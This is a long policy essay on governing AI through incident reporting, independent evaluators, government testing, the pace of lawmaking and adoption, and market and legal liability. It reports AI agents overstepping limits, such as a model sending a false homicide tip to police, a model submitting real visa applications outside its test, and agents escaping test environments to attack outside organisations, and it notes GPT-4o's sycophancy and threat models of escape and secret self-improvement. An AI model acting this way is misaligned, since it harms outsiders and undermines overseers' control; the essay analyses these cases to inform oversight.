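Aviation's method depends on people finding out about failures, and this is harder with AI. When an airliner crashes, controllers usually know within minutes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false homicide tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to practise filling in a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

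Automatic monitors also miss many ordinary faults. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of AI services run over the internet in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. According to Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, public databases of AI incidents depend on news stories and voluntary reports, so they probably overrepresent the harms that journalists find interesting.

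There is also no agreement on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one fault that recurs in many copies of a model is one incident or many. Aviation can measure accidents per departure, which lets anyone compare this year's risk with last year's. AI has no official equivalent, and a rising number of reports could mean that models are getting worse, that people are using them more, or that companies are looking harder for problems.

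Governments have begun to require companies to report AI incidents, mostly after serious harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a reportable incident covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if somebody is killed or hurt. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. New York has adopted California's definition.

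This law didn't apply to the best-known AI incident of the year. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn. The brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and testing, have the serious ones investigated independently, and make sure the fixes happen. A rule that covered only deaths would have missed the United crew's narrow escape in 1974.

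The federal government moved towards the aviation model in October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that bypass its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. It also defines near misses and explains how companies can share reports of them. Hoefer notes that the guidance recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs, looking for the root cause, and strengthening controls before a system is used again.

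For now, companies can ignore the guidance. Hoefer also warns that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, would help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. Aviation dealt with this partly by separating investigators from the people who punish. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, cites a proposal to change Europe's AI reporting rules in the same way, by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. It argues that, without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also cites a wider review of past technologies, from nuclear power to genetic engineering, which found that each offers some lessons for AI but not a complete template.

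American lawmakers have proposed two versions of an investigation board. Senator Edward Markey's would be independent, could subpoena evidence, and would run an anonymous reporting scheme for near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A House bill of November 18 would put a board inside an existing cybersecurity agency and give it no power to regulate or enforce, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports. The NTSB has no enforcement power either, so the lack of it is not much of a weakness in itself. The board's place inside another agency is a bigger worry, as is any limit on its ability to get evidence. Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so they would cover the Hugging Face attack but perhaps not a false tip to the police.

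Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, have called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB, which does not need an airline's permission to examine its wreckage. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the July attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have gained much more access to AI companies in 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees. The team has six people, with company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.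 Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's first report under this arrangement shows both the value of the access and its limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which outsiders could hardly have judged before. It states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is fair, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, whereas the NTSB normally publishes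 the factual evidence behind its findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the companies closely, thinks all four are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

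Evaluators who can examine a model during training are a considerable improvement on those who see it a few weeks before launch. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. However, none of these evaluators can stop a launch, and Reuters reports that experts worry because the companies choose their own evaluators. An aircraft maker can also have great influence over its inspectors. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX on its behalf.

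### Testing by governments

Government institutes could supply the independence that hired evaluators lack. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some leading models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while the NTSB gets roughly $140 million. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that politicians could now soften its findings, though others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

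The centre's testing is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the tests covered.

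A bill introduced on November 10 would make review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

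If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This closely resembles the American drug law of 1938, under which Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market only because she kept asking for more data. Congress did not want the next case to depend on the reviewer, so it changed the law in 1962. The 1962 version is probably the better one to copy for AI.

The bill handles changed products well, because it covers models that a company modifies substantially. But the agency would review a model only before deployment, so the bill would not cover a dangerous training run. The agency would also look mainly for what the model could help people do, whereas pessimists worry more about what the model might do on its own.

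### Harms that people survive

The precedent of aviation and medicines holds for ordinary AI harms, despite the differences between AI and aircraft, because people can still learn from failures. When an AI system leaks private records, hacks a company or gives bad medical advice, people are still alive to work out why, and they can test and repair other copies of the model. GovAI notes that even the limited, voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons.

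Most of the missing safeguards are institutions that governments know how to build, such as an investigator with legal powers and a confidential system for reporting near misses. American aviation didn't have a fully independent investigator or a national near-miss reporting system until the mid-1970s, more than fifteen years into the jet age. The rapid replacement of AI models is a harder problem, because a fix to one version may not carry over to the next. Investigators can still keep a record of past failures and test each new model for them, much as airlines still check for faults that caused crashes decades ago.

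### Harms that nobody could investigate

Crash investigation offers almost no reassurance about a disaster that kills everyone. Near-miss reporting offers a little more, because it doesn't require a disaster. The United crew's mistake had the same cause as the crash six weeks later, and a wider warning might have saved 92 people. If clumsy incidents with the same causes would come before an AI takeover, then recording every time an agent escapes its limits could be among the most useful things people do. A system that waited until it could win would produce no near misses, so dismissing the precedent is sound for such a system, but not for the careless agents of 2026.

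Testing before release could in principle catch a danger before anyone dies, and AI is cheap to test. If a model does nothing disastrous in three million independent runs, testers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a million per run. But that is a poor guarantee for a system that does millions of tasks a day, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as it does when it has a real opportunity to cause a disaster. For irrecoverable harms, the pessimists are right that passing a trial is much weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a drug.

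They may still want to borrow medicine's burden of proof. The company had to satisfy Kelsey that thalidomide was safe, and it couldn't, so she did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. Under a similar rule, a developer who could not convincingly show that a superintelligence was safe would not get permission to build one, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for.

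## Whether law can keep up: the pacing problem and the slow spread of technology

A rule that makes developers prove a system safe is useful only if it takes effect before the dangerous system exists. Legislatures usually take years to write such rules, while AI companies release new models every few months. Pessimists argue that because of this gap, the regulation of older technologies is no reassurance about AI. The most developed answer is that new technologies spread slowly through an economy however quickly engineers improve them, so governments have more time than one would guess from the release dates.

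### Why law lags behind

The American law professor Gary Marchant helped to popularise the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. He argued in 2011 that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. As a result, some products fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others under no real rules.

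In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments can't just act sooner, a problem now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. People can change a new technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, businesses and households have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time deaths were plainly the worse problem, whole towns depended on the car.

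The table shows how long people used some earlier technologies before a government made binding rules about their main dangers.

| Technology | Early milestone | Binding rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1886: Benz patents his motor car | 1966: Congress orders federal safety standards | 80 years |
| Medicines | 1899: Bayer starts selling aspirin | 1938: US companies must show evidence of safety | 39 years |
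| The web | 1991: the public gets access | 2018: EU regulators can impose large fines over personal data | 27 years |
| Aircraft | 1903: the Wrights fly | 1926: the US government starts to license pilots and aircraft | 23 years |
| AI chatbots | 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2026: the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | Under 4 years |

The comparison is rough. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, long before the federal law, and nobody yet knows whether Europe's AI rules will work. The count for AI could also start earlier, with GPT-3 in 2020. But on any reasonable choice of dates, lawmakers have acted sooner on AI than they did on cars or medicines.

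The old delays also depended less on how fast laws could be drafted than on when enough politicians wanted to act. Congress passed the 1938 drug law the year after the sulfanilamide deaths, and it passed the car law within a year of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Legislatures can move quickly after a shock, but this offers little reassurance to people who think the first great shock from AI might leave no chance to respond.

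During the long wait for a car safety law, people adapted in other ways. American deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, as roads, drivers and hospitals improved, and have fallen by about another three-quarters since. A country can survive a delay like that, but around 50,000 people a year were still dying on American roads when Congress acted.

AI does seem unusual in how much the product changes while lawmakers work. Cars in 1966 were faster and heavier than those in 1936, but they killed people in much the same ways, so a law that took decades to pass still suited them.

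### AI laws and models since 2021

| Year | Rules | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act (April) | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in preview |
| 2022 | EU governments agree a common position on the Act (December) | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests (October); EU negotiators agree the Act (December) | GPT-4 |
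| 2024 | The Act enters into force (August); Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate (August); California's governor vetoes a safety bill for the most advanced models (September) | OpenAI's o1, in preview |
| 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order (January); EU bans on some uses apply (February), then duties on general-purpose models (August); California (September) and New York (December) enact laws on the most advanced models | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
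| 2026 | The California and Illinois laws take effect (January); the EU postpones its duties for high-risk uses (July); the Commission can fine general-purpose developers (August); six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House (September) | GPT-6 Astra |
| 2027 | New York's law takes effect (January); the first high-risk duties apply in the EU (December) | Not yet known |
| 2028 | The EU's remaining high-risk duties apply (August) | Not yet known |

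The European case fits Marchant's description quite well. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and governments were still discussing how to add them when ChatGPT appeared. Copilot, which completed lines of code, had appeared about two months after the proposal. By the time the Commission could fine anyone over a general-purpose model, developers had agents that could break into another company's systems.

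But slow lawmaking explains only part of the delay. EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release, but regulators could not impose fines under those rules until 32 months after the agreement. Lawmakers deliberately gave companies most of those 32 months. They later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028.

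Political choices also shaped AI law in the United States, though the term "pacing problem" suggests that officials were acting as fast as they could. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left the federal government relying on voluntary agreements, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

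Lawmakers can also partly address the pacing problem by writing a general law and letting officials update the details. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, by the estimate in MIRI's treaty proposal, so it falls below the threshold although it was among the strongest models of its time. The Commission can change the threshold, or classify a particular model as a systemic risk, without a new Act. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days because they already had the power to do so.

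### The case that society has time

People who think AI will change the world slowly have a favourite example in electricity. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

In *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror*, the economist Paul David (1989) used this history to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Owners of steam-powered factories had stacked the floors around one large engine, which drove every machine through belts at the same speed. They had to place machines according to how close each needed to be to the engine, so workers had to carry the product back and forth between them.

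At first, factories that switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine and gained almost nothing. Buteau, summarizing David's paper in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that the gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

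Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the development of a new ability from its use. Once a model can read contracts, a company still has to build a product that works with a law firm's files. Some lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and eventually firms, courts and insurers have to change how they work. A better model speeds up only the first of these steps.

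In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One newer hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms.

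This precedent relies on the delay between invention and use. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If that is right, regulators can concentrate on hospitals, banks and employers, and don't need to keep up with every new model. They add that even AI that improved itself would face external limits, such as regulation and the need for real-world experience. They describe their framework as a prescription as well as a prediction, since they want people to keep those limits in place.

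Critics sometimes read the claim too broadly. The reviewer at Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so the reassurance doesn't cover it.

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) supports part of the comparison. It lists time lags and the need for other investments among the factors that slowed earlier technologies and also affect AI, but it allows that AI adoption may differ.

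### The reply from people who expect speed

In mid-2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Days before the group began writing, Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot on his social network X, and it began posting as "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

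The group also argues that AI can spread without any institution deciding to adopt it. A hospital needed meetings, a budget and training sessions to adopt the sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing a question. The essay cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

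Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mislead because they count trivial uses along with risky ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but many of them used it for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent a year earlier. This narrower measure is the better guide to whether doctors are handing over decisions, and it barely changed while headline figures rose sharply.

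The two sides also disagree about whether AI needs slow experience of the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took two decades because developers could only safely deploy them gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows only that today's AI learns inefficiently from examples. A commenter who has taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted this. His students steer correctly without understanding how, so he suspects that people rely on a lot of inherited skill that an AI would lack. The two decades are therefore good evidence of how regulators and companies handle a dangerous product, but weaker evidence of a limit on all future systems.

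The most important disagreement here is about who has to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the important users are AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. It expects AI companies to use their own models for AI research and sees no particular obstacle, since they are expert users and face little regulation. If so, the slow spread of electricity is a poor comparison, because the danger could fully develop among a few thousand employees while the rest of the economy was still running trials.

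The group also objects to waiting for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. The essay compares this to early March 2020, when some people expected the new coronavirus to follow its growth curve and others said that most of the world, most of the time, does not change quickly. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that things will stay normal. But a single striking case is weak evidence about AI, and the essay itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as an example on the other side.

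### Where the two sides agree

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the essay "mostly talks past us". They don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

Two months later both sides signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is *strong AGI*, their term for systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years, things will not be normal at all.

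They still disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would need long interaction with the real world, which would slow it down. The other signatories think automated AI research could produce it, and their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. This disagreement matters more than the rest of the dispute about adoption. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will see strong AGI coming through years of use. If they are wrong, a company could have it before customers notice much change.

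The statement also contains a considerable concession to the pessimists. All the signatories agree that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) kept the framework but said it holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. He denied, though, that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

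People who expect little time have begun to propose ways to gain more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### What the adoption figures show

ChatGPT spread quickly, reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this early growth because people try a much-discussed app out of curiosity, and they note that the total only doubled over the following year. But growth later sped up, and weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI.

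In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, published in August 2026, cites a global survey of workers in which 14 percent used generative AI daily and 6 percent used agents.

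Businesses have moved more slowly than individuals. Fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they were using AI to produce goods or services. The bureau later broadened the question, and under the new wording the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to the summer of 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so they will probably get there sooner, but AI is still spreading among firms far more slowly than ChatGPT grew. At a historians' meeting in November 2026, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

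The figures from inside AI companies are very different. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings and has an interest in the result. Even so, it reported a larger change in how it works in six months than American firms as a whole reported in eight.

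AI can write most of a project's code without doing most of the research. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI does four-fifths of that instantly. The project still takes 76 percent as long as before, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. To make research five times as fast, AI would have to instantly do work that takes up 80 percent of the project's time, including choosing what to test and waiting for results. The joint statement also says that automating one part of research leaves some other part as the bottleneck.

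Evidence on that other part favours Narayanan and Kapoor for now. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's index of their essays, concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, though, and the models will improve.

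Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes a workshop on automated AI research whose participants disagreed about how fast it might advance and how much it would matter. But they agreed that it could be a source of major strategic surprise, since whoever had it might gain a compounding advantage. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with them.

Most firms are adopting AI at an unremarkable pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but AI companies are adopting it very quickly, as the AI Futures Project expected.

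### Dangers that need adoption and dangers that don't

Whether slow adoption gives society time depends on who has to use a system before it can do harm.

| Danger | Who has to use the system first | Time gained from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment, biased hiring | Many employers | Years |
| Bad medical or legal advice | Individuals, often without asking their employers | Little, though people can correct each case |
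| Faulty advice to governments or armed forces | A few offices | Little |
| A serious cyberattack or help with a biological weapon | One capable user or thief | Almost none |
| Agents that escape control in training or testing | Nobody outside the developer | None |
| Secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI | Nobody outside the developer | None |

The precedent of electricity is quite reassuring about job losses, because employers have to reorganise before they can replace many workers, and governments can watch them do it. That doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Collingridge's dilemma still applies in full, because by the time the harm is obvious, many firms will depend on the system that causes it.

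Slow adoption can make misuse worse. An attacker can start using a new model on the day he gets it, while the water company he attacks may take years to buy better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into such defences. Against phishing, for example, they prefer email filters and browser protections to models that refuse to write the emails. That is sensible advice, but it depends on hospitals, utilities and small firms adopting the defences quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts that they will adopt them slowly.

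The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest counterexample to the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, because it happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the failure came from weak isolation and poor monitoring, and that ordinary security work would have prevented it. They do argue that it is feasible to control AI systems without solving alignment. But that reassurance depends on how good a developer's security is, not on how slowly the public adopts the product.

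Pessimists are largely justified in setting aside the electricity precedent for dangers inside an AI developer. AI companies can use a new model for AI research immediately, without the delay that made electricity manageable. Whether anything else could make these dangers manageable depends on outsiders learning what happens in the laboratory.

Collingridge's dilemma is milder for unreleased models. Nobody outside the company relies on them, so the company can easily change or delete them. But the people who could see a danger early are the company's own staff, and regulators hear about it only if someone tells them. Evaluators embedded in the company help with that, on terms the company accepts.

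Laws only partly cover what AI developers do internally. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. The AI Futures Project counted no laws against catastrophic misalignment in mid-2025, but California passed one that September, covering models that escape their developer's control. It requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. By Anthropic's figures, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading a quarter of it in about six months, or two reporting periods.

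## Market pressure and legal liability

Companies have reasons to make AI safe even where no statute requires it. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers to a competitor whose product is safer, and people hurt by the product can sue. Lawmakers don't have to foresee the danger, because the company pays for whatever harm it causes.

Market pressure has worked in other industries. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The airline never recovered its reputation, and about eighteen months later it merged with a smaller carrier and took that carrier's name. The pressure worked because customers knew which airline had crashed, could fly the same routes with other airlines, and were themselves the people at risk.

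### Faults that users notice

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model began to praise almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, and many users complained. No regulator had to step in before OpenAI restored an earlier version, which it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within about a week of the release.

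But OpenAI had also consulted its users before the launch, and their feedback misled it. The small number who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's own tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, so it went ahead. It later added one and said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

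Users later defended GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Market pressure can remove faults that annoy customers, but customers may pay extra for a fault they enjoy, even if it is bad for them.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Lawsuits can address some harms that don't show up in sales. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that year, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Chatbots leave a written record of every exchange, which makes these harms much easier to trace than the effects of air pollution. The parties can still dispute whether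 the conversations caused the death.

The number of cases grew quickly in late 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints the same week. They note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. On October 27 the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that GPT-4o had advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. OpenAI said the case involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died.

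Oregon followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 17, seeking at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The sum reflects the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or could use it. The state cites tests of ChatGPT for Teens in which the chatbot offered no source of help in a quarter of the conversations that called for one.

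These claims are still allegations, and they may take years to resolve. In the best-known earlier case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died in 2024 after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge let his mother argue that the chatbot was a defective product, but her case never reached a verdict because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

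Even so, the sums could become large enough to give companies a strong reason to fix faults that affect many identifiable people. Oregon has a little over 1 percent of the American population, so if every state claimed and won at the same rate per resident, OpenAI would owe about $160 billion.

Liability can also protect people who never bought the product. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Neither man could have protected himself by choosing a different chatbot, so market pressure alone would not have helped them.

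### Why a rare disaster gives no warning in sales

Customers can compare products only by their past records, and, as with nuclear weapons, a clean record is weak evidence of a low risk. A careless company with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an enormous disaster has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.999¹⁰), so buyers would usually see no difference between it and a careful company.

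Customers would also have little reason to act on a difference in safety if they saw one. A customer who switches to a safer but less useful AI bears all of the inconvenience but shares the reduction in risk with everyone else. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Someone who holds that view can still sensibly use the best chatbot available, since cancelling one subscription will not slow AI development.

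Investors don't supply the missing pressure either. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. Anthropic still held the largest initial public offering in history that November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Investors may have judged correctly that the incidents would cost Anthropic little. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so other people's losses affect it only if investors expect the company to have to pay for them.

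### Rivalry and Anthropic's pledge

A careful company can also lose ground to its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of pausing the training of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's report on the change was titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

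Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if the careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the world may be no safer. That could well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that competition will make AI safe. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and the public gains little if a rival builds the same model a few months later.

On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training after that year's incidents. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. So companies can still make short delays despite their rivalry, especially when a competitor is delaying too.

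The companies themselves now ask for common limits. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor AI better, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Amodei wants Congress to impose limits because he thinks only a law would bind everyone. Neither proposal would be necessary if customers already rewarded the safest developer.

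### A company can lose only what it has

Lawsuits could in principle correct all this by making a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains why they fail when the harm is very large. He calls people *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay their victims everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 than one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

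Let *L* be the harm an accident would do, *y* what the company owns, and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident when the company spends *x* on care. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that is always liable for its accidents and cares only about its expected losses minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, because it can't pay more than it owns. If *y* is smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care.

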